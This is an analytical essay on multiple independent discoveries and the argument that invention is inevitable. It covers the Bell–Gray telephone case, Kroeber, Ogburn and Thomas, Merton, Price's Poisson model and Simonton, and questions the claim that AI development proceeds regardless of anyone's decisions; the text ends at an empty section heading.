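# Multiple Independent Discovery and the Claim That Invention Proceeds Without Individual Decision

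## What is a multiple discovery, and what is it said to prove?

A multiple discovery, or multiple for short, is a discovery or invention that two or more people or teams make independently. Newton and Leibniz both worked out calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Since the early twentieth century, sociologists have treated such cases as evidence that technical advance is in some sense inevitable, and that no particular inventor's choice makes much difference to it. Some people now apply the same reasoning to artificial intelligence and conclude that if one company declines to build a system, someone else will build it, though perhaps later.

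The telephone is a favourite example. On 14 February 1876 Marcellus Bailey, an attorney for Alexander Graham Bell, filed a patent application in Washington under the title "Improvements in Telegraphy", which, as the Telecommunications History Group points out, did not mention the word "telephone". On the same day Elisha Gray, a professional inventor of telegraph equipment, filed a caveat on "the art of transmitting vocal sounds or conversations telegraphically". A caveat was a notice that an inventor had a concept and meant to develop it and apply for a patent later. In *Two Paths to the Telephone*, the historian David Hounshell (1981) explains that both men proposed to make a wire vibrate in a liquid in an electric circuit, so that the circuit's resistance, and so its current, rose and fell with the voice. The Commissioner of Patents held that Bell's application had come in earlier in the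 day. Gray could still have forced a formal contest by filing a full application at once, but his attorney advised against it, his financial backer wanted him to work on telegraphs, and he dropped the matter. Bell received his patent three weeks after applying.

Even the order of the filings is in dispute. The patent office marked Bell's application as the fifth filing of the day and Gray's caveat as the thirty-ninth, but a column in the Delaware Gazette, *Whatever evidence there is, is in favor of the caveat having been filed first*, puts Gray's caveat several hours ahead. The order matters a good deal to who deserved the patent, but much less to whether two people had the idea.

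### Terms

Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, gave the name "multiples" to discoveries that more than one person or team makes independently. They may make the discovery in the same week, or one may make it years after another without knowing of the earlier work. A singleton is a discovery that, as far as anyone knows, only one person or team made. The grade of a multiple is the number of its independent discoverers, so the telephone, on the usual account, is a doublet. The discovery of sunspots has a grade of four, according to the list that the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published in 1922, because Galileo in Italy, Scheiner in Germany, Fabricius in Holland and Harriott in England all made it independently in 1611.

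All of this depends on independence, which means that no discoverer learned the result, or a decisive part of it, from another. Discoverers can know about their rivals and still meet this condition, and Bell and Gray knew a good deal about each other. Bell heard about Gray's experiments in the spring of 1874 and sped up his own. By 1875 their patent applications for telegraph equipment were in conflict, and Hounshell reports that each man suspected the other of spying. In October of that year Gray wrote to his attorney that Bell seemed to be putting all his energy into a "talking telegraph". Ericsson's company history, *Bell, Gray and the invention of the telephone*, denies that the shared date was a coincidence, claiming that Gray heard about Bell's application and hurried to submit his own.

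Hounshell's chronology is more favorable to Gray. Later in October 1875 Gray watched two boys playing with a pair of cans joined by a string and saw how to build the electrical equivalent, but he was busy with telegraphs and left the idea alone for more than three months. If this is right, Bell's application can at most have led Gray to file sooner. Some doubt remains about Bell's independence. Most of his application concerned a different, electromagnetic device that he had tested in July 1875 and that became the basis of the first commercial telephones. The passage on the liquid transmitter was an afterthought, and Hounshell notes, without resolving it, that there is some question as to how and when it entered the final text. If the passage owed anything to Gray's caveat, then Gray alone invented that element and it was copied into Bell's application.

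### The hero and the idea in the air

Multiples are a problem for what historians call the heroic theory of invention, the view that inventions and discoveries come mainly from unique individuals of genius. The theory explains the telephone by Bell's training in speech, his stubbornness and his luck. It has trouble explaining why Gray had the same device on the same day, and one way to avoid the problem is to accuse somebody of theft. The journalist Malcolm Gladwell, in *In the Air* (2008), thinks that much of the quarrelling over Bell and Gray arises because writers who suppose that great ideas are precious cannot easily believe that one of them arose in two places at once. He points out that five people came up with the steamboat and nine with the telescope.

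The rival view is that discoveries are "in the air". They belong to the intellectual climate of a time and place, and whoever is working on the right problem there will find them. Gladwell does not apply this view to art. He says elsewhere in the essay that a dozen Salieris would not add up to Mozart's *Requiem*, and he complains that people judge science and invention by a standard that suits art. In *Simultaneous Invention*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly says that most big, good ideas come to more than one person at once, which is why countries have patent offices to settle who was first.

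Many people have thought that ideas are "in the air." Merton counted Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein among those who had noticed multiple discoveries and drawn a similar conclusion from them, and he traced the main elements of the hypothesis back to Francis Bacon.

The French thinker Jacques Ellul took a more sweeping position in *The Technological Society*, which appeared in French in 1954 and in English ten years later. Ellul used "technique" to mean any method, mechanical or not, that people adopt because it is the most efficient one available, including methods of organising labour or running an economy. His thesis of self-augmentation is that technique grows by its own momentum, almost without decisive human intervention. Multiples are obvious evidence for this thesis, but it does not strictly need them. Self-augmentation could be true even if every invention were made only once,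 provided that each followed from earlier ones and depended little on anyone's will. Someone who accepts that multiples are common could also reject Ellul's thesis, by holding that the many people who were ready to invent a thing were all making real choices.

### The argument in premises

Set out in order, the reasoning from multiples to the unimportance of individual decisions runs like this:

1. People working apart have made many inventions at about the same time.
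2. The best explanation is that they drew on the same knowledge and tools and responded to the same demand.
3. So each inventor is replaceable: if one had not made the invention, someone else would have.
4. So no individual's decision determines whether the invention comes.

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) is a recent and unusually frank version of the argument. The three write for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to join it, so they have an interest in the conclusion. Their examples include Bell and Gray, as well as Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, who in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic, both found how to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through the mixture. They also cite the jet engine, which Hans von Ohain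 in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain reportedly first ran within about a month of each other in 1937.

Examples like these establish that multiples happen. Premise 1 is that they happen often, and testing that requires a count rather than a handful of famous cases.

The telephone makes Premise 2's explanation look attractive. In 1872 Western Union, the dominant American telegraph company, adopted a system that could send two messages along one wire at once, one from each end, which doubled its network's capacity without any new wire. Anyone in the trade could see that an inventor who managed four messages, or eight, could charge almost any price. Gray saw this, and so did Bell, who read about the new system in a Boston newspaper. Both decided to send several musical tones along a single wire, with each tone carrying a message. Sending the mixture of tones that makes up a voice was not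 a large step from there. The parts were also available, since Gray's old firm had made and sold devices that varied the resistance of a circuit by dipping a metal rod in liquid. Hounshell supplies all these details, and they make the two filings look much less like a freak coincidence.

But for premise 2 to hold, this has to be the *best* explanation, which means it has to be better than the alternatives. When many people try many things, some coincidences will occur by chance. News may have travelled between the inventors. Or the two inventions may have been less alike than their shared name suggests.

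Step 3 of the argument moves from what happened to what would have happened. For a doublet, this is a small step, because without Bell, Gray's caveat would still have been in the Patent Office. A singleton had no second inventor, so one has to reason by analogy from the inventions that did. Gladwell goes further even for the telephone, saying that if both men had drowned, "some Joe Smith somewhere would likely have come up with the telephone instead".

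Step 4 turns a claim about inventors into a claim about decisions. Barnett and colleagues claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever choices anyone makes now. Critics attack this step most. Luke Drago, for example, thinks that people can steer which technologies come first (*Technocalvinism*), and Jan Kulveit objects that the argument leaves no room for agency on a larger scale than the individual (*Jan Kulveit's Shortform*).

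### Four different claims

People who use this argument tend to conflate four conclusions: that the inventor is replaceable, that the invention is inevitable, that its date is fixed, and that nobody decides. It is possible to accept some of these without the others, and they require different evidence.

Replaceability is the most modest claim. Kelly (2010) writes in *Convergence* that if discoveries were bound to happen, we should expect inventors to be mere conduits, interchangeable and almost random. To show that an inventor was replaceable, one needs a second person who was close to the same result, had not taken it from the first, and would have carried on. Gray clearly meets the first requirement and probably the second, but the third is harder to establish. In October 1875 he told his attorney that the talking telegraph had no commercial value at present, and in June 1876, after watching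 Bell demonstrate a working telephone at the Centennial Exhibition in Philadelphia, he still expected its commercial value to be limited. Gray could have taken Bell's place in describing the device, but the filings of 14 February do not show whether he would have pushed for its adoption as Bell did.

The claim that an invention was inevitable is about the world rather than a person, and it can be conditional or unconditional. Merton claimed conditional inevitability. He wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. This does not specify how the investigators came to work on it. The unconditional claim, that the invention was coming whatever anybody did, is far stronger.

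The ideal test of either would be to run history again. Measure for Measure's *Multiple discoveries and the nature of scientific knowledge* (2024) recounts the same debate among biologists about evolution. Stephen Jay Gould thought that replaying the tape of life with even a minute change would produce a wildly different outcome, and Simon Conway Morris disagreed. Nobody can replay the tape, so people look for the closest substitute. Barnett and colleagues point to the Aztecs and the Spaniards, whose civilisations had developed apart for more than 10,000 years before 1519 and who both had irrigated farming, currency, the concept of zero and monumental stone buildings. These parallels are valuable evidence because contact cannot explain them. But "irrigated farming" is a much looser description than "a wire vibrating in a liquid", and looser descriptions are easier to match.

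Lists of multiples cannot include discoveries that were possible at a given time but that nobody made, called nulltons here. If nulltons are rare, then ripe conditions do produce inventions. If they are common, the historical record makes invention look more inevitable than it is, because it includes only the inventions that somebody made.

Even if an invention was bound to come, its first inventor may have brought it forward by thirty years. The claim that the date is fixed therefore depends on how much later the invention would have appeared without its first inventor, which can be called the replacement delay. Short gaps between independent discoverers, across many cases and not only the famous ones, would be evidence that this delay is short. Patent dates are a poor guide to those gaps, since a rival's filing can prompt one's own. Multiples do not always have short gaps either, because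 Merton's definition includes rediscoveries made years later. Barnett and colleagues do think that inventions follow quickly once they are possible. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that the computing power to train a model at the level of GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. But they do not claim that the date is fixed. The one real choice they allow is about timing, namely whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to begin it.

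The remaining claim, that nobody decides, is close to Ellul's. It covers governments, investors and whole professions as well as lone inventors, so supporting it requires showing that no person or body with the power to refuse could have changed the result by refusing. Barnett and colleagues seem to recognise that multiples alone cannot show this, because they turn at this point to prohibitions that failed, such as Britain's nineteenth-century ban on exporting industrial machinery. In the case of the telephone, Gardiner Hubbard, who was paying for Bell's experiments, kept telling him to stick to the multiple-message telegraph, and Samuel White, who was paying for Gray's, told Gray the same. Gray obeyed and Bell did not, and anyone who holds that nobody decided has to say what would have happened if both men had obeyed.

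## What did the early lists of simultaneous inventions show?

The first of the texts that made multiples a subject for social scientists, Alfred Kroeber's *The Superorganic* (1917), was mainly about heredity. Many educated people in the early twentieth century thought that a civilisation was as good as the inborn abilities of its members, and eugenicists hoped to improve both by breeding. Kroeber, an American anthropologist, thought they had confused civilisation with inborn ability, and he used simultaneous discoveries to distinguish the two.

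### Kroeber and the hundred Aristotles

Kroeber accepted that people inherit ability and that inventors have a lot of it. But he thought that any large group of people, in any century, contains about the same proportion of very able ones. The Athenians of 550 BC and 450 BC came from the same stock but achieved very different things, so heredity cannot explain the difference. The change was in their civilisation, meaning the knowledge, tools and ideas that people get from one another by learning. Kroeber wrote that a hundred Aristotles among cave-dwellers would have done less for science than a dozen "plodding mediocrities" in the twentieth century. On this view, inventing takes talent, but the civilisation determines what can be invented.

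Multi, independent discoveries fit the view that the content of a discovery does not come out of the discoverer's own mind. If it did, two people would have no particular reason to arrive at the same one together. Kroeber's main example was natural selection, which Darwin kept to himself for twenty years and published only when Wallace came up with it too. Kroeber imagined that Wallace had died at sea among the Malay islands and that Darwin had then died of an illness before publishing. He was sure that others would have made the discovery almost at once, because if Wallace was so close behind Darwin, more people must have been close behind Wallace.

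He named none of them, though. His other reason was that the alternative seemed absurd, since it would make the course of history depend on whether a germ happened to lodge in one man's body. But people who think individuals matter believe something very like that, so calling it absurd will not change their minds.

Kroeber's treatment of Gregor Mendel is odder. Mendel worked out the basic rules of heredity by 1865, but hardly anyone noticed. In 1900 Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich Tschermak each found the same rules within a few weeks of one another. Kroeber was certain that if all three had missed them, six other people would have announced them within a year. He said that Mendelian heredity dates not from 1865 but from 1900, because it "could have been discovered only then".

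But Mendel did discover the rules of heredity in 1865. Kroeber seems to mean that biologists could not use them until 1900. That may be true, but it concerns when people will take up a discovery, not when someone can make it. If discoveries that come too early don't count, no early discovery can be evidence against Kroeber. Taken at face value, the case suggests that someone was likely to find the rules sooner or later, and also that one man could find them thirty-five years before the next three did.

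Kroeber's remaining examples are brief. Priestley and Scheele both discovered oxygen. Cailletet and Pictet both liquefied oxygen in the same month of 1877 and announced their results at a single session. Adams and Leverrier both predicted the planet Neptune. Kroeber also included the South Pole, which nobody had reached before two expeditions did so in one summer. The South Pole is a strange example, since everyone knew where it was and both expeditions had set out to reach it. But it illustrates one ordinary way multiples arise, when several people race toward a goal they all know about.

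Kroeber conceded that Beethoven, born in Newton's place, would probably not have worked out calculus, but he thought the point was not vital to his argument. It matters a good deal for replaceability, because if ability comes in narrow kinds, far fewer people could have replaced Newton than there were equally gifted people alive at the time. Kroeber also said that social scientists refuse to deal with individuals because individuals are of no use for their purposes. That is a reasonable method for an anthropologist, but nobody who follows it can find that an individual made a difference.

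### The list of 148

Kroeber thought that such cases would fill a volume, but he did not count them. Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, using material Dorothy Thomas had been collecting. According to *Innovation Without the Word* (2013), William Ogburn was among the first academics to study technological innovation systematically.

They took their cases from published histories of the sciences, from astronomy to psychology, and of practical mechanical inventions. Where the histories disagreed, they followed the general practice. They left out the circulation of the blood because Cesalpino's contribution in 1571 and Harvey's in 1616 seemed too different to count as one discovery. They put question marks beside doubtful names and dates, and wrote "claimed by" for cases still in dispute, such as the telescope and the steamboat. They thought their most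 serious difficulty was that one person's contribution was often more complete than another's. For instance, Kant and Laplace both proposed that the solar system formed from a cloud of gas, but Laplace worked out the idea in more scientific detail.

The article's title is about inventions, but most of the entries are scientific or mathematical. The last group on the list, practical machines such as the sewing machine, the balloon and the typewriter, has only 13 entries, though the telegraph, the telephone and a few other devices appear elsewhere. This limits what the list can show about technology, because an inventor may need a workshop, a backer and eventually a buyer, while a mathematician can usually develop an idea alone.

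Some of the dates are also further apart than the phrase "simultaneous invention" suggests. In 1838, Bessel, Struve and Henderson each measured the distance of a star by its parallax, its apparent shift as the earth moves. But the list also pairs Saccheri in 1733 with Lobachevsky in 1840 for a result in geometry, and Archimedes with Stevinus, who wrote in 1608, for the principle of hydrostatics, a gap of more than eighteen centuries. If Archimedes and Stevinus did find the principle independently, then very different cultures can produce the same idea, which counts against the view that the state of a culture determines when an idea arrives.

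Ogburn and Thomas gave two causes of invention: the mental ability of a population and the state of its culture. Ogburn thought that ability in any population roughly follows a bell curve, and that inventors come from the upper end. *William Fielding Ogburn*, a memorial article, describes him as treating ability as nearly constant from one century to the next. A constant cannot explain why inventions are common in one period and rare in another, or why calculus arrived in the 1670s and not the 1370s, so the explanation has to be culture. Ogburn thought the proverb that necessity is the mother of invention was only half true, because people had always needed to stop their babies dying, but for most of history that need did not produce the medicine.

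This is a good explanation of why invention speeds up and slows down, but it does not show that inventors are replaceable, because a supply of talent can be steady and still be small. If every generation in Europe contained exactly three people capable of inventing calculus, the supply would be constant, but the early death of two of them would still matter a great deal.

Ogburn asked why nobody had invented the aeroplane ten years earlier, and answered that it needed a light and powerful engine, among many other things. But he admitted that nobody could describe all the conditions well enough to predict when an invention would appear. He suspected that "chance" was mostly a name for the conditions people had failed to identify.

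The wheel was harder for him to explain. He thought that people had very probably invented it only once, although rolling logs and draft animals can hardly have been so rare. He reasoned that other conditions must have been missing elsewhere, perhaps metals, cutting tools or suitable ground. He may well have been right, but the same explanation could be given for any invention that failed to appear somewhere. It therefore does not support the theory until somebody identifies the missing condition and checks that it was missing.

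### Merton and the hidden multiples

In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, Merton (1961) hypothesized that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, including those that look like singletons, or discoveries made only once. He said the singletons need a special explanation, whereas most people who notice multiples treat them as the exception and singletons as normal.

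Merton also noticed that several people had independently arrived at the idea of multiples itself. Besides more famous names, his list of them includes Samuel Smiles, the Bolshevik Nikolai Bukharin and the editorial writers of the London *Times*. Merton called the idea a hypothesis "confirmed by its own history", and complained that people kept rediscovering it without developing it further.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the three founding texts of the subject were not independent and so count as one discovery, not three. The same memorial article reports that Kroeber and other anthropologists heavily influenced Ogburn in the years after 1914, and nearly all of Kroeber's examples, apart from the South Pole, reappear in the list of 148. Merton had read both earlier texts.

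Merton argued that some multiple discoveries are hidden because a second discoverer can be missing from the record, for example because he didn't publish. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts an example from Merton's article. Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century chemist and physicist, left many discoveries in his papers that remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again. Until somebody read Cavendish's papers, anyone counting would have recorded each of those discoveries as a singleton.

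Scientists can also get scooped, when someone working independently on the same problem publishes first. In 1958 an editorial in *Science* described a new American organisation, the Bio-Sciences Information Exchange, which was partly meant to spare researchers the distress of finding, as they prepared to send off a manuscript, that someone else had already done the work. If a scientist gives up at that point and never publishes, the rival's discovery looks like the only one. Merton found a similar worry in 1828, when followers of the French social thinker Saint-Simon complained that scientists worked in haste and isolation because a competitor might get there first.

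In some cases, several people know they are racing for the same result. Merton (1968), in *Behavior Patterns of Scientists*, picked out the race for priority in James Watson's memoir of the discovery of DNA's structure, with its rivalry between the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge and Caltech. On a smaller scale, Freud persuaded his colleague Josef Breuer to publish their joint work early because the French psychologist Pierre Janet had anticipated some of Breuer's results. Freud also remembered fondly the years when he worked alone and could let his publications lag far behind his knowledge, since he had no priority to defend. A discoverer with a close rival publishes sooner, which makes the rival less likely to finish independently. The record may therefore show only one discoverer even when many people were working on the problem.

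Historians and biographers had recorded much about multiples and priority disputes, as Merton acknowledged, but hardly anyone had studied them systematically. He attributed this neglect to mixed feelings among scientists, who want credit for being first but also think they should be modest. He and his collaborator Elinor Barber found more than 150 occasions on which Freud showed an interest in priority. Freud's biographer Ernest Jones had described many of them himself, yet wrote that the subject merely bored Freud.

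Merton's best evidence for hidden multiples comes from Cavendish, because it includes a second discovery that actually happened. A manuscript that was ready to send is nearly as good. Races are weaker evidence, since they show that scientists believed a rival was close, and that rival may have been stuck. People also get scooped and get into races when they work on popular problems, so we can learn little from these examples about a discovery by someone working on a question that nobody else had thought to ask.

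### What it would take to replace a genius

Merton still thought genius was real. He rejected the choice between the heroic theory and an environmental theory in which geniuses make no difference. In his account, great scientists are precisely the people whose discoveries others would have made anyway, but it would have taken a considerable number of less talented scientists to make them. He called one genius the "functional equivalent" of that group.

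Newton appears five times in Ogburn and Thomas's list, for the shape of the earth, the inverse-square law, calculus, the parallelogram of forces and the law of inertia. The others credited with these discoveries are Huygens, Halley, Leibniz, Varignon and Galileo, none of whom is credited with all five. If Newton had died young, each discovery might still have been made, but it would have taken several people working on different problems at different times. Ogburn and Thomas date the inverse-square law to 1666 for Newton and 1684 for Halley.

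This reconciliation is sensible, and it makes the replaceability claim much less dramatic, because someone can be replaceable in Merton's sense even if losing them would set science back by years. The example also shows how capable the replacements must be, since Galileo, Huygens and Leibniz were major figures themselves. Galileo died before Newton was born, and it is hard to believe that Newton's law of inertia owed nothing to him.

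Part of Merton's evidence was that scientists of undoubted genius took part in so many multiples. But this evidence covers only the work that someone else duplicated. It leaves open whether the rest of their work, which has always mattered most to proponents of the heroic theory, was also replaceable.

### What a list leaves out

A list of multiples doesn't show what share of all discoveries were multiples. Ogburn and Thomas's list of 148 would be the same whether the histories they used described 300 discoveries or 15,000. With 300, about half would be multiples, which would be strong evidence against the view that discoveries come from unique individuals. With 15,000, about one in a hundred would be, and multiples would look like the occasional coincidences one would expect anyway. Adding more examples would not settle the matter without a count, made by the same rules, of singletons, the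 discoveries made only once. Researchers eventually attempted counts with a denominator. *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025), for example, covers more than 40 million journal articles.

Ogburn anticipated part of this objection. He granted that a striking list of inventions made only once could be drawn up, but he thought it would mean little, because once an invention is widely known nobody has reason to invent it again. Merton's hypothesis about singletons builds on the same idea. The point is fair, and it means that any count of multiples is likely to be too low. *Multiple Discovery* (2026) reports that critics still object that the theory does not account for singletons.

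The hypothesis can be made to fit almost any case. If two people made a discovery, it was a multiple. If one person made it, the others stopped when they heard the news. If nobody made it for a thousand years, the necessary knowledge had not accumulated. Someone who reasons this way will never find a discovery that counts against the hypothesis, so the discoveries that fit it are weak evidence for it.

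Merton could best reply that people who nearly made a discovery leave traces, such as notebooks, half-finished drafts, letters to colleagues and complaints about having lost a year's work. So the hypothesis does predict something. A fair test would pick discoveries at random from those recorded as singletons, then search the papers of everyone who was working on related problems at the time. If most searches found a rival who was close to making the same discovery, Merton would have a strong case. If most found nothing, he would have to explain why, and poor record-keeping could be only part of the explanation. Cases like Cavendish's cannot replace this test, because historians know about them only through the traces that survived.

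Merton himself pointed out a second missing denominator. Historians usually know who solved a problem, but not how many other people worked on it and failed. He concluded that nobody could say how many scientists, and how good, it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. The number of people working on a problem greatly affects what "inevitable" means. Suppose that each team has a 30 per cent chance of solving a problem within ten years, independently of the others. The chance that at least one team solves it is 30 per cent with one team, 83 per cent with five and 97 per cent with ten. A historian looking back at the ten-team case will probably find a multiple and may well call the discovery inevitable, although no single team was likely to make it.

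Merton raised this because governments were spending much more on research, and officials wanted to avoid "wasteful duplication" by not paying several groups to do the same work. He thought this could be a serious mistake for difficult and important problems. Duplicate discoveries help confirm a result and make it less likely to go unnoticed, as Mendel's did. He also warned that if funders cut the number of groups on a problem to one or a very few, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable", at least for some time.

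## Does the number of discoverers per discovery fit chance?

The arithmetic that applies to ten teams working on one problem also applies to a whole science. Suppose many people work on many problems, and each person has a small chance of solving any given problem. Luck alone will then leave some problems with one solver, some with two or three, and some with none. If real multiples follow the same pattern, they may need no further explanation, such as a zeitgeist, or spirit of the time, that leads several people to the same result.

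Chance produces a Poisson distribution in such cases. According to Lancaster University's *Poisson distribution*, people mostly use it for infrequent events that occur at random with a fixed probability.

### Price's orchard

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price applied the distribution to discoveries by imagining a thousand blindfolded people who each reach at random for one of a thousand apples. The people stand for scientists and the apples for possible discoveries. A multiple occurs when two people reach for the same apple.

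Each person has a 999 in 1,000 chance of missing a particular apple. The chance that all thousand people miss it is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.368, so about 368 of the apples stay on the tree.

The other numbers depend on the average number of people who reach for each apple, which statisticians write as μ. It equals the number of people multiplied by the chance that each of them reaches for that apple, so here it is 1. The share of apples that exactly k people reach for is

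e^(−μ) × μ^k ÷ k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. There is an easier way to get the same numbers. Start with the share that nobody picks, which is e^(−μ). Multiply it by μ to get the share that one person picks, multiply that by μ/2 to get the share that two people pick, then by μ/3 for three people, and so on. With μ = 1, the 368 unpicked apples lead to 368 with one picker, 184 with two, 61 with three, 15 with four and 3 with five.

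Merton's collection of multiples, which *Is Science Inevitable?* puts at 264 cases from between 1600 and 1950, looks rather similar:

| Number of discoverers | Expected by chance (1,000 possible discoveries, μ = 1) | Merton's cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | unknown |
| 1 | 368 | not on the list |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | fewer than 1 | 11 |

The model also gives 264 apples with two or more pickers, which is exactly Merton's total. This match means nothing, because nobody knows how many discoveries were possible between 1600 and 1950, and a thousand is the number of apples that makes the totals agree. The evidence is in the proportions of doublets, triplets and quadruplets, which are about what luck would produce.

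The fit is much worse at the bottom of the table. Chance would produce fewer than one discovery with six or more discoverers in the whole collection, but Merton had eleven. The other rows can be checked by comparing neighbors. In a Poisson distribution, the ratio of triplets to doublets is μ/3, the ratio of quadruplets to triplets is μ/4, and the ratio of quintuplets to quadruplets is μ/5, so each ratio gives an estimate of μ, and the estimates should agree. Merton's numbers give 0.85, 1.33, and 1.76. The later estimates come from few cases and could be off by a lot, but the rise is consistent with the excess of discoveries with six or more discoverers. Discoveries with many discoverers are more common than they would be if every discovery had the same odds.

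There are at least two possible reasons. Some discoveries may be easier to make than others, so more people make them. Or the high counts may be unreliable, since a famous dispute like the one over the telescope attracts many claimants, some of whom may have heard about the invention from others.

Even so, the model makes multiples much less surprising. The historian John Hedley Brooke recalls that Pierre Duhem, who wrote on the history of physics, thought historians could never suppress their astonishment at simultaneous discoveries, however many they saw. Price's orchard produces 264 of them by chance alone. It also produces 368 singletons. Merton thought singletons were multiples that somebody had forestalled, but in the orchard nobody forestalls anyone. Most of the apples that anybody picks have one picker because the other 999 people reached for other apples.

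### The apples that nobody picked

If μ is 1, the model implies that about 37 per cent of possible discoveries are never made, which is awkward for people who think discoveries are inevitable. These missed discoveries, called nulltons, outnumber the multiples.

Someone who believes in inevitability could reply that μ is much higher. If it were 3, only 5 per cent of possible discoveries would never be made, and 80 per cent would be multiples, which is close to what Merton thought. But then there would be as many triplets as doublets, and Merton's collection has three and a half times as many doublets as triplets. For μ to be 3, historians would have to have missed triplets far more often than doublets. That seems unlikely, since a second discoverer is easier to miss when there is no third to draw attention to the case.

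If historians have overlooked many doublets, μ should be lower. Suppose they missed half the doublets but found every triplet. The true numbers would then be 358 doublets and 51 triplets, which would make μ about 0.43 and mean that about 65 per cent of possible discoveries were never made. So finding more multiples can make discovery look less inevitable, if the new ones are mostly doublets.

The orchard also suggests an answer to Merton's question of how much duplication of effort is worthwhile. Up to some point, more people working on a problem make a solution much more likely, and beyond that point they hardly help. Merton called the right amount the "functionally optimum amount of redundancy", and said that he had barely formulated the problem, let alone solved it. It is easy to solve in the orchard. Doubling the number of pickers, from μ = 1 to μ = 2, cuts the share of apples missed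 from 37 per cent to 14 per cent. Raising μ to 3 cuts it to 5 per cent, and raising it to 4 cuts it to 2 per cent. Out of every hundred apples in the orchard, the first extra thousand pickers find 23 that would otherwise have been missed, and the third extra thousand find only 3. The right stopping point for a funder depends on how much an apple is worth.

Merton also attacked the old argument that all but one of the discoverers were superfluous, since the others would have made the discovery anyway. He called it logically airtight and sociologically false. The orchard shows one flaw in it, which is that nobody can tell in advance which pickers will be superfluous. If a funder had sent half of them home to avoid duplication, μ would have been 0.5, and 61 per cent of the apples would have stayed on the tree.

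An apple that nobody picks this year may still be there next year. If another thousand blindfolded people come each season, an apple has a 37 per cent chance of surviving one season, 14 per cent of surviving two and 5 per cent of surviving three. Someone eventually picks nearly every apple, provided people keep coming and the apples don't rot. This is quite close to Merton's conditional inevitability. The 37 per cent is the share of discoveries missed in one period, and most of those are delayed rather than lost, though some delays may be long.

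### Luck, genius or the spirit of the time?

*Abstracts 1-199*, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton's summaries of his own early work, describes several tests of chance against its rivals. In 1978 he compared the Poisson distribution with two collections of multiples, Merton's and that of Ogburn and Thomas, and found that it predicted almost all the variation in the number of cases at each grade. This is consistent with the poor fit at high grades. In Merton's collection, 253 of the 264 cases had five discoverers or fewer, so a model can get all the others wrong and still account for nearly all the variation.

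Simonton concluded that the true number of multiples may be much larger than the lists suggest, especially at low grades. He also concluded that a large proportion of possible discoveries and inventions fail to appear, so technical and scientific advance is largely indeterminate. In his view, luck matters so much that the theory of great geniuses is no more tenable than the theory that society determines everything.

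His next study, in 1979, covered 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. He tested the distribution of grades, in general and within disciplines. He also examined how a scientist's eminence related to the number of multiples they took part in and to whether they came first. Overall, chance explained the results best, and the zeitgeist came second.

The tests of eminence matter because part of Merton's evidence about genius was how often great scientists appear in multiples, as Newton does five times in the list of 148. But a scientist who makes five times as many attempts at discovery will also appear in about five times as many multiples, even if each attempt is as random as anyone else's. Simonton found a similar pattern in a study of ten distinguished psychologists, concluding that the chance of any one publication becoming important stayed about constant, both over a career and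 from one career to another. If that also holds for physicists, Newton's five entries may owe more to the number of attempts he made than to a higher chance of success in each. Ten psychologists are a small sample, though, and the ability to make that many serious attempts at hard problems is itself rare.

The formula requires only that many people make attempts, that each attempt has a small chance of producing a given discovery, and that the attempts don't affect one another. Careful scientists with good plans can meet all three conditions, so a good fit doesn't show that they worked at random. The formula also doesn't explain how many discoveries are available, how many people are looking for them or what those people are able to do. These are the things Kroeber, Ogburn and Merton meant by the state of a culture. In 1300 the value of μ for calculus was presumably close to zero, and by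 the 1670s it was not. The zeitgeist could determine μ while chance determined which discoveries were made and who made them. Simonton ended the 1979 study by combining features of all three theories in a single account based on probability.

The chance theory rules out a strict determinism under which every discovery appears when its time comes. If μ was 1, a discovery whose time had come had a 63 per cent chance of being made.

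### Does news stop the repetition?

Price's pickers never communicate, so his model omits the effect of publication. Once a result is published, most people stop working on it, so a first discovery should make a second one less likely. Brannigan and Wanner (1983) built a model around this idea in *Historical Distributions of Multiple Discoveries and Theories of Scientific Change*. According to Simonton, they used a "negative contagious" Poisson distribution, which belongs to a version of the zeitgeist theory that stresses communication.

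Contagion here means that one discovery of a result changes the chance of another. Positive contagion makes further discoveries of the same result more likely, as one case of measles makes others more likely, while negative contagion makes them less likely. In an ordinary Poisson distribution, the variance, a measure of how widely the numbers spread around their average, equals the average. Negative contagion makes the variance smaller than the average, because news of a discovery keeps it from accumulating many independent discoverers. Positive contagion makes the variance larger than the average.

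Simonton replied in 1986 that the ordinary Poisson distribution is the contagious one with contagion set to zero, and that contagion in the data was very near zero. The average and variance were so nearly equal that the two models made almost the same predictions. In both, multiples are less common than singletons or nulltons, and nulltons make up over a third of all possible discoveries. He estimated contagion from three collections (Merton's, Ogburn and Thomas's, and his own) and found it small and positive in each. It would have to be negative if news of a discovery stopped others from repeating it.

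This is a good reply to the particular model, but it would be odd to conclude that news does not discourage anyone. If discoveries differ in difficulty, the easy or fashionable ones will have many discoverers and the hard ones few, which raises the variance and can produce exactly the same distribution as positive contagion. Nobody can tell the two apart from the grades alone, so news may well have suppressed repeats while differences in difficulty pushed the variance back up.

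Communication could also explain why so many multiples are close together in time. If news of a discovery ends the search, a second discoverer has to finish before the news arrives, so every multiple will be nearly simultaneous. Simonton made this point in another 1986 article, where he added a restriction of this kind to the chance model. If he is right, the closeness of the dates, which strikes most people as the best evidence that a discovery was ready to be made, may be due more to how fast news travelled. The explanation also fits exceptions such as Mendel, whose work was too little known to stop anyone from repeating it.

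### Why the grades cannot count what was missed

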